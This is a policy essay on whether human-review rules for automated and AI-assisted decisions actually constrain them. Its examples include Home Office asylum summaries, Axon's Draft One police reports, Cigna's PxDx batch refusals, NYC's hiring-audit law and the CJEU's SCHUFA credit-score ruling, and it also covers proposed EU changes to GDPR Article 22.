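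Critics have also questioned whether the tools save time in practice. Open Rights Group calculates that monthly asylum decisions have fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29%. This is weak evidence against ACS, because the number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June 2026. Caseworkers may have had fewer cases to decide, or been left with the hard ones.

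### Police reports and the first draft

An asylum caseworker who doubts a summary can check it against the transcript. A police report is often the first written account of an incident, so if software drafts it, there may be no earlier text to check it against.

Axon, an American company that makes body cameras for police, sells a tool called Draft One that uses ChatGPT to draft the narrative part of a police report from camera audio. The officer uploads the audio, edits the draft and exports the report. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges then treat the report as the officer's account.

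So it matters which statements the officer wrote and which the model wrote. Suppose a report states that a driver "became agitated". If the officer wrote this from memory, it is evidence of what the officer saw. If the model inferred it from a raised voice on the recording and the officer left it in, it is much weaker evidence. After reading the draft, the officer may also come to remember the scene that way and give honest but mistaken testimony.

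In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reviewed police records, software settings and Axon's manuals. It found that readers often could not tell which parts of a report came from the software. Some departments could not find the reports that had been written with it. In September 2024, a police captain in Lafayette, Indiana, told a Politico reporter who was surveying seven agencies that there was no way to search for them. EFF got the same response from that department six months later.

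EFF also claims that Axon seems to have designed Draft One deliberately to avoid audits. The findings show that the design makes audits difficult, but they don't prove that Axon intended this. Axon points to the tool's audit log as its main transparency measure, but EFF found little in the examples it obtained about how officers used the software. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, chose a simpler remedy by telling police they would not accept any narrative produced with AI.

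California chose to regulate the drafts instead. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls California the first American state to require officers to disclose AI use in reports, although EFF had earlier named Utah among the states passing laws on the technology. Under the California law, as LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) explains, every police agency must adopt a policy on AI-assisted reports. The main requirements are:

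- the report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote it fully or in part;
- the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true;
- the agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report;
- the agency must keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which footage it worked from.

Requiring a signature is an ordinary human review mandate. Requiring the draft to be kept is more unusual, because it lets an outsider compare the text an officer received with the text they signed. EFF supported the bill for this reason, arguing that defence lawyers, judges and supervisors could see which parts came from the software.

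A police department might worry that lawyers would use an early draft full of software mistakes to discredit an honest officer. The law partly addresses this by providing that the draft is not the officer's statement, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A stored draft is also limited as evidence of review, because it shows what the officer changed but not whether they checked the unchanged sentences or never read them.

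Errors in court papers have so far been easier to expose, because anyone can look up a cited case, whereas nobody outside the Home Office can check what a summary left out. Britain's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited two non-existent cases while opposing appeals against extradition, and admitted that they probably came from generative AI. Rowe reports in *CPS caught citing 'non-existent' cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* that the CPS identified the "operative cause" as human error, because the reviewing lawyer had not checked the cases. Somebody raised the problem before the hearing, so the false citations did not affect the judgment.

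### Why a draft might still improve decisions

A fair comparison has to start from how well officials decide without these tools, and in British asylum work the results are discouraging. The borders inspectorate's *An inspection of asylum casework*, covering June to December 2025, calculated that 54% of decisions received one of the top two quality grades, against a target of 75%. The Home Office put the figure at 62%. In a separate exercise, Home Office staff examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 rested on too little evidence.

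The inspectors found caseworkers recording relevant facts poorly and failing to explore important ones. Nearly all of this happened before ACS reached every caseworker. A tool that reliably listed each reason a claimant gave for fearing return could catch what caseworkers miss when they tire of reading a 50-page transcript. Inspectors also found files with no record of why an official had granted the claim. A draft of the reasons would give a later reviewer something to examine, even if it could not prove what the official was thinking.

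The other argument for the two tools is that together they might save an hour per case, which a caseworker could spend on the doubtful parts of a claim. Whether that happens depends on managers. The Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025, and about 84% of the caseworkers who answered the inspectors' survey believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. If managers use the saved time for more cases, the tools will speed up decisions without adding any judgement to them. A supporter could reply that a faster decision matters a lot to someone who has waited months in a hotel.

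Staff turnover makes the long-term effect harder to predict. Caseworkers typically left after about 11 months, so by the spring of 2027 many of the people deciding claims will never have worked without an AI summary. Staff in Allegheny County may have caught wrong scores partly because they had learned the job before the tool arrived.

### How to test the effect of a draft

The most informative test would use closed files for which independent experts have already listed the important facts. Every official would get the full transcript. Half would also get a complete summary, and the other half would get a summary that omits one important fact, such as the questions about the brother. If officials read the transcript, the two groups should make similar decisions.

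Suppose 200 officials in each group decide the same claim, and 60% grant it with the complete summary but only 45% with the other. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It would show that the summary determined what some officials knew, even though they all had the evidence. A third group with no summary would show whether having one is better than having none. The case for ACS would be much stronger if officials with summaries mentioned more of the experts' facts in their decisions than those without, including on files where the summary had its normal rate of faults.

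A similar experiment could test the value of having officials write their own reasons. All the officials would first record which way they lean. Some would then write their reasons from scratch, while others would edit a finished draft supporting that leaning. If more people in the first group changed their minds, and experts agreed with most of the changes, providing a draft would remove a useful check. If nobody in either group changed their mind, the draft would save time and do little harm.

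### Who determines what the text contains

The prompt and the template shape a generated text before an official opens it. The prompt is the standing instruction to the model. "Summarise the basis of the claim in one page" and "list every reason the applicant gives for fearing return" could produce very different accounts of the same interview. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt for ACS. The template has a similar effect. A heading such as "inconsistencies" makes the model more likely to list some, and a template without a heading for family members may leave no place to mention the brother.

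Someone also chooses which sources the tool uses. ACS summarises only the interview, so its summary does not cover a medical report in the same file. APS covers only the Home Office's country notes and its answers to country information requests. Most pilot users surveyed thought it could be developed further, for instance with more sources. The Home Office says it deliberately limited the tool so that caseworkers would not rely on it too much. Draft One works from audio, so a gesture gets into the draft only if someone mentions it aloud or the officer adds it later.

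The specialists' marking form also sets a threshold. A summary fails with a consistency score of 2 but not with a 3, and whoever wrote the form decided that leaving out important facts would not be enough for a fail.

The model version can change the results. Open Rights Group says both asylum tools use GPT-4o, while WIRED says they use GPT-4, which OpenAI plans to retire in January. Both models are old by 2026. A newer one might make fewer mistakes, but it could also leave out different things, so neither the pilot nor the 203 checked summaries would show how well it works. If a supplier withdraws a model, the agency has to choose a replacement and decide how much to test it, though the caseworker's screen may look the same.

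The last choice is which records to keep. California's law requires police to keep the AI draft so that others can compare it with the signed report. In an asylum appeal, the judge can read the interview transcript and the refusal, but would also need the summary given to the caseworker to find out whether it left out the brother.

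## Does the review rule itself cause control to move?

Different people influenced cases they never saw by writing the Home Office's prompt, removing ICE's release recommendation and telling DUO's staff which students to look for. These examples don't show that a human review mandate gave them that influence. They might have had as much, or more, if no law had required a person to decide.

To show that the review rule moves control, researchers have to compare how much upstream choices, such as defaults and thresholds, determine outcomes with the rule and without it. Evidence that reviewers defer to the software only describes what happens with the rule. Even if reviewers accept 97% of what the software proposes, its designers have less control than they would if nobody reviewed anything.

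Suppose a health insurer decides to cover a blood test only for certain illnesses, and as a result its software flags 1,000 more claims a year for refusal (an invented figure). The number of those claims that the insurer actually refuses measures how much control the list of covered illnesses has.

| How the insurer decides | Extra refusals |
| --- | --- |
| Software refuses flagged claims by itself | 1,000 |
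| Software flags claims and a doctor must approve each refusal | 700 |
| Doctors decide from the file and sometimes consult the list | 200 |

If the insurer would otherwise have let the software decide alone, the review rule cuts the extra refusals from 1,000 to 700. If the insurer would otherwise have left the decision to its doctors, and is using software only because a doctor's signature makes that lawful, the rule raises them from 200 to 700. Someone who sees only the 700 extra refusals can't tell whether the rule raised or lowered the number.

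Adding a reviewer to a fully automated process shouldn't increase the designers' control, except in special cases like the take-it-or-leave-it deductions. Evidence that the review rule itself shifts control to designers must therefore come from cases where the rule made an organisation automate more.

### Cigna's batch refusals

Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, handled these reviews for some cheap tests and procedures.

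Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify each test. Its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") software compares the codes on a claim with the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to one of the company's medical directors, who signs refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. At five minutes per claim, it would take more than 10,000 hours, or two months' work for about 30 full-time doctors.

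In its published reply, Cigna says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, it automatically pays 94% of the claims checked this way, and the refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims. It also says the software uses no AI and its medical directors review mismatched claims. The percentages help gauge how much harm PxDx could do, but they don't show that a doctor considered any of the refused claims. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, defends it, but he told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims.

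ProPublica's account of the years before Cigna introduced PxDx is more useful for the causal question. A nurse and then a medical director would review a claim before Cigna refused it. Their review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna just paid claims that were smaller than the cost of reviewing them.

In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying for every autonomic nervous system test, which can help detect nerve damage, without opening the files. It added the test to the PxDx list after its officials estimated that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If each refusal had required a $200 review, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the estimated saving.

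The high cost of review had therefore protected patients whose files no doctor ever read. PxDx removed this protection by making each signature cost almost nothing. If no law had required a doctor, Cigna could have refused mismatched claims without a signature, and might have started sooner. The list exists because it saves money, and the review rule, if it had any effect, seems to have delayed the list.

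The rule probably influenced how the system worked. A former official who helped conceive PxDx said the team thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone" and asked the company's lawyers, who approved it. The batch signature looks like a way to satisfy the law with minimal effort. Healthcare Finance News reports on a lawsuit alleging that PxDx evades the individual review the law requires. Cigna disputes the allegation.

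Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, offers a rough comparison. Cigna says Medicare refuses a claim administratively when the diagnosis code is not appropriate, without giving the treating doctor a chance to discuss it with another doctor. If so, a code list has at least as much control when nobody has to sign the refusal as when somebody does. ProPublica describes Medicare's system more narrowly, as one that stops payment on wrongly coded claims and doesn't reject anything on medical grounds.

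A signature could still strengthen the list by making patients less likely to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a signed letter saying that his $350 vitamin D test was not medically necessary. He appealed, lost, and then won when an outside doctor reviewed his records. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. Some of those who didn't appeal may have trusted the doctor's signature, but former employees said many patients would rather pay a few hundred dollars than go through an appeal. Comparing appeal rates for signed and unsigned letters would show whether the signature matters.

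### Laws against the quick signature

California and Arizona have since passed laws that require more than a signature. California's took effect in January 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another competent, licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

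The California law applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" and covers reviews done after treatment, so Cigna's point that PxDx contains no AI would not exempt a similar system. It also lets regulators inspect the software and requires insurers to review its performance periodically. It still allows software to approve claims by itself.

According to a summary by the Arizona Legislature (2025), Arizona already required a medical director to make and sign any refusal of prior authorisation, an insurer's advance agreement to cover a treatment. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, also covers claims for treatment already given. The director must review each refusal individually, use "independent medical judgment", and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. An earlier House version would have banned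 using AI to refuse claims, but the final text doesn't mention AI.

Arizona now requires the director to exercise judgement on prior authorisation refusals but no longer requires a physical signature, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. Insurers must still record who was responsible.

Neither law sets a minimum time per case. In Arizona, a director who glances at the file before accepting the software's answer could argue that they did not rely on it "solely". But if insurers comply properly, refusing a small claim will again cost more than paying it. The list would then determine fewer outcomes, the opposite of what we would expect if the review rule itself caused control to move to the list.

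Insurers could respond to the laws in a way that does shift control. Both laws apply only to refusals based on medical necessity, so an insurer might treat a mismatch between a test and a diagnosis as a billing error, or stop covering the test. Software could then refuse the claim without a doctor. If the insurer made that change to avoid review, the review requirement would have moved control from its doctors to whoever writes the coding rules. This is only a prediction, but claims data could test it.

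### New York's exemption for human judgement

New York City's Local Law 144 doesn't require human review, but it gives employers a reason to say that people make the decisions. Since July 2023, employers that use certain hiring or promotion software must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants.

The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) says that this means an employer does at least one of the following:

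- relies solely on the software's output, such as a score or ranking;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including a human decision.

Two employers can therefore buy the same software and only one will need an audit. The rule does cover early stages of hiring, so an employer that uses software to screen CVs for interviews needs an audit even though a person makes the final choice.

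The test about weight is easier to escape than it looks. Suppose an employer ranks applicants using a software score that counts for 30% and two managers' ratings that count for 35% each, all out of 10. If the managers give almost everyone a 7 or an 8, their ratings together can separate most applicants by at most 0.7 points, while software scores ranging from 1 to 10 can separate them by up to 2.7. The software would determine most of the ranking, but the employer could argue that it needs no audit because the software score has the smallest weight.

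*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that few employers published audits or notices. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for these as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. A later search by Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 audit reports by early November 2024.

There is a little evidence that the other employers had added a token human to escape the law. Some employers said on their websites that they didn't rely solely on automated tools, which isn't enough for an exemption but suggests that they thought a person's involvement helped. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts on the audits and found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

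Wright and colleagues stress that a missing audit doesn't prove an employer broke the law, and they list seven other possible reasons for it. For example, the employer may not use software the law covers, may not know about the law, or may have put the report where applicants can't find it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, which could mean that they had no such software or that people had enough say in hiring decisions for the law not to cover it.

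Employers also had a reason to hide results. The law sets no limit on bias, but a published audit could help someone sue under federal discrimination law. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, which is consistent with employers withholding unfavorable audits.

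Weak enforcement is another explanation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes an audit that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city department responsible for the law had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When they tested the city's complaint line, 75% of their calls never reached the department. An employer with so little chance of being caught can ignore the law without bothering to appoint a token reviewer.

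According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. However, researchers had already identified all 32 companies as publishing audits, so neither the department's check nor the Comptroller's can show how many other companies had wrongly treated themselves as exempt.

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. In that case, the law gave control back to people. If an employer instead reduces the weight of the score to avoid an audit, its managers also gain some control, at least on paper. Local Law 144 is therefore fairly good evidence that an exemption for human judgement can keep a score from being inspected, but it offers no example of an employer giving software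 more control because of the exemption.

### Swedish municipalities and Robodebt

Municipalities in Sweden decide who gets social assistance. For some years, local government law did not clearly allow them to delegate these decisions to software. Trelleborg nevertheless let software decide some applications by itself, while other municipalities had software prepare decisions that an official then signed.

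This comparison of automation with and without a reviewer can't show whether the review rule itself causes control to move. All the municipalities were subject to the same law, so something else must explain why they chose differently. Those that kept an official may have wanted Trelleborg's system and added a signature for legal safety, in which case the law slowed the transfer of control to software. Or they may have automated only because a signature made it seem acceptable. Planning documents from the time could help distinguish these explanations, especially if they record what each municipality would have done under a clearer law.

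The municipality of Trelleborg gave routine decisions to software without using a reviewer's signature to justify it. This is evidence against the claim that control moves only when a rule requires human review.

Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials looked into mismatches between tax records and the income that people on benefits had reported. Under Robodebt, the government removed most of these checks and let software calculate debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year.

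This fails when, for example, someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13. Their income averages A$500 a fortnight over the whole period, so they appear to have hidden A$500 of earnings each time they claimed, and they owe money unless they can prove otherwise. The scheme produced unlawful debts on a large scale.

Control moved to whoever chose the averaging formula because the government removed human checks. An official who asked for this person's payslips would have seen the mistake at once. That is a strong argument for review, but only if the review brings in new evidence. If officials had been required to sign off debts in batches and told to treat the average as proof, they would have approved the same debts.

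Growing caseloads, as at the Dutch student grant agency, or the wish to save money, as at Cigna, can be enough to move control to system designers. A threshold that strongly influences the decisions a reviewer signs is therefore weak evidence that the review rule caused the shift.

### A study that could settle it

It is plausible but unproven that the review rule itself causes control to move to defaults and thresholds, and the cases here count against this as a general rule. It is most likely to happen where an organisation could not have automated without a reviewer and where signing off takes the reviewer almost no effort. The evidence is stronger for a narrower claim, that involving a person can help an organisation avoid having its thresholds inspected.

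Experiments like the one in Dane County can't show whether the review rule causes control to move, because they give reviewers a finished system and vary only what the screen shows. A study that tests this has to vary the rule and then let organisations redesign their systems in response.

Researchers could use Arizona's law to test this by comparing refusals of cheap tests there with refusals in a similar state without such a law, before and after July 2026, using the same method as Albright in Kentucky. If refusals on medical grounds fell by 8,000 relative to the other state while administrative refusals for the same tests rose by 6,000, three-quarters of the lost refusals would have reappeared as administrative ones, which no doctor reviews. That would be good evidence that the rule moved control upstream. If administrative refusals stayed level, the law would have restrained the insurers.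 However, national insurers may change their systems in both states at once, which would hide the effect.

A government introducing new software in many local offices could run a cleaner test. It would require a signature on every software-assisted decision in a random half of the offices and make signatures optional in the rest. Every office could choose how much to automate, if at all. Once the offices had settled into their routines, researchers would move the threshold slightly for a random sample of cases in each office and count how many final decisions changed.

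If the threshold changed 5% of decisions in offices with the signature rule and 3% in the others, the rule would have increased upstream control. The reverse result would mean the rule had protected the reviewers' influence. The comparison would have to include offices that kept deciding by hand, because the main question is whether a signature rule leads such offices to automate. The study would also have to use decisions that the law allows software to make alone. In the EU, that would exclude many of the most serious decisions.

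## Have courts and regulators reached the earlier stages?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, so an organisation that scores people can try to avoid it by arguing that someone else makes the decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued this, and the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected the argument in December 2023. According to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the case was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

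### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy people are, but doesn't lend money itself. It places each person in a group of people with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to estimate, for example, how likely the person is to repay a loan.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) arose after a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, because of negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score, 85.96%, and a broad outline of its method. It refused to reveal the factors behind the score or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

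OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Wiesbaden judges had noticed a problem with SCHUFA's defence that only the bank decides. Someone who faces a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If SCHUFA's defence is right, it doesn't have to explain the score, and the bank, which might have to, doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. OQ could ask both companies and still not find out why she had scored 85.96%.

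### How the Court reached the score

The CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions.

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word. Citing the same recital as Davis and Schwemer, the Court read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a credit score.
- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and nobody disputed this.
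- **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies for a bank loan, a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that such a score affects the person significantly.

The Court also warned of a "lacuna in legal protection" if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision. Companies could then get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them, and people in OQ's position would lose the right to an explanation.

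The Court therefore held that an agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Like the EDPB, the Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so such a score is prohibited unless one of the three exceptions applies.

The Court looked for human involvement at the scoring stage rather than at the bank, so a loan officer can't take the score outside Article 22 just by signing the refusal. The officer's behaviour still matters under the third condition, because a bank that often lends to people with low scores is not drawing strongly on those scores. The ruling therefore addresses token review much better than a rule based only on whether a person signed.

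### What "draws strongly" leaves open

Verfassungsblog points out that the same score could be a decision if a bank refuses everyone below a certain score, but not if another bank treats it as one factor among many. But SCHUFA must inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know which bank, landlord, employer or insurer will use the score, or how.

Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose, for a reasonable fee, a person's score and the main factors that lowered it, regardless of how the score is later used. Under his proposal, agencies would know in advance what they have to do, but even scores that lenders barely use would be prohibited unless an exception applied. The American rule avoids this drawback because it requires disclosure without prohibiting the score.

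The Court did not say how often a bank must follow a score to draw "strongly" on it. "Almost all cases" was enough here, but the answer is less clear for other systems. Supervisors in Allegheny County followed the default to investigate high-risk families 82% of the time, and Dane County's commissioner imposed cash bail in 52% of the cases where the printout recommended it. Neither is subject to EU law, but a European agency with similar figures could not tell from this ruling whether its scores count as decisions.

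A refusal rate can also be a poor measure of how much a score matters. In this invented example, two banks each receive 100 applications from people with low scores:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals when staff see the score | 95 | 60 |
| Refusals if staff did not see the score | 70 | 10 |
| Refusals caused by the score | 25 | 50 |

The score changes twice as many outcomes at Bank B as at Bank A, even though Bank A refuses almost everyone with a low score. Most of Bank A's low-scoring applicants also have low incomes or other debts, and the bank would have refused them anyway. A bank could measure the score's effect by hiding it in a random half of applications, as the Dane County trial did with its printout. An applicant can't run that experiment, which is a good practical reason for courts to accept a simple refusal rate as evidence.

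The test works better for deference than for constraint. At DUO, staff selected only 6% of the students in the two highest risk categories, so a high score did not lead to a check "in almost all cases". Yet they were about 15 times as likely to select these students as those in the three lowest categories. A score can therefore strongly affect whom an agency examines even if most people with high scores don't face a check.

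It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. The CJEU tied the risk of circumvention to a three-party situation in which one company had the information and another made the final decision. DUO both calculated the score and chose the students. Such an agency could argue that its employees make the only real decision. A student could reply that the Court's broad definition of "decision" doesn't depend on how many organisations take part, and that an agency shouldn't gain an advantage by handling the whole process itself.

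### The threshold belongs to the bank

The court treated the score as a decision largely because of how banks use it. Many lenders automatically refuse applicants below a certain score, according to Verfassungsblog. OQ's score of 85.96% would have been too low for a bank with a threshold of 90%, but high enough for one with a threshold of 85%.

SCHUFA can explain how it calculated OQ's score of 85.96%, but it can't explain why a bank requires 90%. If the bank's software refuses OQ without human involvement, that refusal may be a second automated decision, in which case the bank would have to explain its part. If an employee reviews the application properly, the bank can argue that Article 22 doesn't cover its refusal. OQ might then get a full explanation of the score but no explanation of the threshold.

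A right to human intervention could have a similar gap, because the organisation responsible for the automated decision has to provide the intervention. For the credit score, that organisation is SCHUFA. A SCHUFA employee could correct a false entry about an unpaid bill, but couldn't make the bank grant the loan or lower its threshold.

It is also uncertain which exception a credit agency could use. SCHUFA has no contract with the people it scores, but the GDPR's contract exception refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", which might include the bank. The agency would still have to show that the score was necessary for that contract.

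### What German law asks of a score

The third possibility is an exception in national law. The Wiesbaden court had to examine whether Germany's data protection act contained a suitable one, according to Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023).

Section 31 of that act deals with upstream choices more directly than most human review mandates do. As quoted by the CJEU, it allows businesses to use a score in decisions about contracts only if the data behind the score are demonstrably relevant to the predicted behaviour, under a scientifically recognised statistical method. The score can't be based only on addresses. An unpaid debt can count only in certain circumstances. One is that a final court judgment has established the debt. Another is that the creditor has sent at least two written reminders and given a timely warning about the effect on the debtor's credit record, and the debtor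 hasn't disputed the debt.

These conditions concern the choice of data and method, which a loan officer can't easily check. A similar rule would have been a problem for DUO after the law changed in 2015, when DUO's criteria no longer clearly predicted misuse among the remaining students. But section 31 doesn't specify where a bank should set its threshold.

The Wiesbaden judges doubted that section 31 could make SCHUFA's practice lawful, because it regulates the use of a score, not its creation. They also noted that if creating a score was not an automated decision, as SCHUFA argued, the GDPR might not allow Germany to impose section 31's extra conditions.

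The CJEU left the question about section 31 to the German courts, but said that an adequate national law must require appropriate statistical methods and measures to correct inaccurate data, reduce errors and prevent discrimination. The law must also give people the same rights, such as human intervention, as the other two exceptions do. Once a score counts as a decision that national law authorises, the legal safeguards therefore apply to the model as well as to the human reviewer.

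### What counts as real involvement

Regulators and legislators have taken several approaches to token review. Under both the European regulators' 2017 guidelines and the UK's Articles 22A to 22D, the test is whether a person is meaningfully involved.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps, avoids part of the problem because it doesn't limit human review to decisions made "solely" by automated systems. It provides for human oversight of those systems and human review of decisions that they take *or support* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026, *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*). A platform therefore can't escape this review just because a manager confirmed the software's suggestion.

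| Test | What it examines | How far upstream it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 guidelines | The reviewer's authority, competence and use of the data | The reviewer only |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Human involvement, including the role of profiling | Mainly the reviewer, but also the profile's influence |
| SCHUFA ruling | How strongly a third party relies on a score | The score, with the threshold as possible evidence of reliance |
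| Platform Work Directive | Decisions that software takes or supports | Software that influences a human decision |

Suppose a bank tells its loan officers to refuse anyone with a score below 90% unless there are exceptional circumstances. One officer is well trained, can approve any loan and spends 20 minutes on each file. Of the 50 applicants who score below 90%, she refuses 48.

She would probably satisfy the 2017 guidelines, unless the bank's instruction means her authority isn't real. Under the UK text, her work looks meaningful, but the large role of the score counts against the bank. Under the SCHUFA ruling, 48 refusals out of 50 would be strong evidence that the agency's score is itself a decision.

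If the bank lowers its threshold to 85%, some of those 48 people will get loans, although neither the officer nor the agency has changed anything. The bank doesn't have to justify choosing 90% instead of 85% under any of these three tests. The UK wording comes closest to addressing the score's influence on an individual case, but a regulator could apply it without asking about the threshold.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

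The European Commission published its Digital Omnibus proposal on 19 November 2025, according to noyb's *Digital Omnibus Report V3* (2026). The proposed GDPR changes are separate from the amendments, already law, that postponed parts of the AI Act.

The German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Datenschutz-Reform* that the Commission wanted to allow fully automated decisions in certain circumstances. Article 22 already allows them under three exceptions, but the form of the rule matters because the CJEU's broad reading of "decision" relied partly on the need to protect people through a prohibition. A rule framed as a permission could impose the same conditions, but would give courts less reason to read the term so broadly.

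The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, soon moved away from the plan. Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, circulated a first compromise draft dated 20 February 2026 (Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026). In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22. Netzpolitik.org also reported that the draft would keep the existing ban.

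A later draft still addressed automated decisions in recital 38, which restated people's right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not replace its articles. In June, the Council presidency listed the draft's main GDPR simplifications in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). None concerned automated decisions, and recital 38 had not changed since the previous draft.

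The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Summaries of it, including Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), describe many changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22. This suggests the Council kept the February deletion.

This evidence is not conclusive, because summaries leave things out and other deleted provisions did return. The June draft had dropped the proposed Article 88c, on using personal data for AI. By October a version of it had returned as Article 88bis, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The exact wording of the October text therefore matters more than the deletions the Council agreed to in the spring.

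### Access to the score and the threshold

The Council's position could affect upstream choices even if Article 22 stays the same, because it also changes the right of access. OQ's case began with a request for her data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), an article on a study by the European Trade Union Institute, notes that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. The study concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens data protection for all workers in the EU.

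Lewis Silkin explains that under the Council's version, an organisation could treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention". One example is a person who sends many nearly identical requests purely to cause harm. Some governments had wanted to let organisations refuse a request if they had only "reasonable grounds to believe" that it was excessive or abusive. In June, the presidency warned that lowering the burden of proof could affect people's rights and lead to more disputes.

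The test for refusing data requests matters to someone investigating a threshold. Suppose 300 drivers suspect that an app suspends anyone whose fraud score passes a certain level. One driver's data might show only a single score and a suspension, but data from all 300 could show roughly where suspensions begin. The company might call 300 similar requests a coordinated attack. If it has to prove that one person sent repeated requests only to cause harm, it should struggle to refuse drivers who each asked once for their own data. Refusing them would be easier if the test depended on what the company reasonably believed.

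The Council would also relax the duty to inform people in some low-risk situations. The revised draft that Agence Europe described excluded employment and dealings with public authorities from this exemption, so an employer or a benefits agency could not have used it to keep a scoring system secret.

Ponce Del Castillo argues that weakening the GDPR could also make it harder to use rights under other laws. The Platform Work Directive, for instance, would still entitle a worker to human review, but the worker might have less evidence about what the software did. Similarly, she argues that removing an organisation's duty to document its processing can leave courts to reconstruct the facts later.

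### Parliament's position

The European Parliament has not adopted its position. Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?* reported that members had submitted 1,840 amendments by the summer of 2026 and that the lead negotiators hoped for committee votes before February 2027. Netzpolitik.org's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* gives February as the expected date for Parliament's position. Negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission can start only after Parliament adopts it.

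The result is hard to predict. The Paypers, citing the privacy group noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, while the centre-left has tried to keep the existing ones. It also reports that far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. These are general positions on the package, not votes on Article 22.

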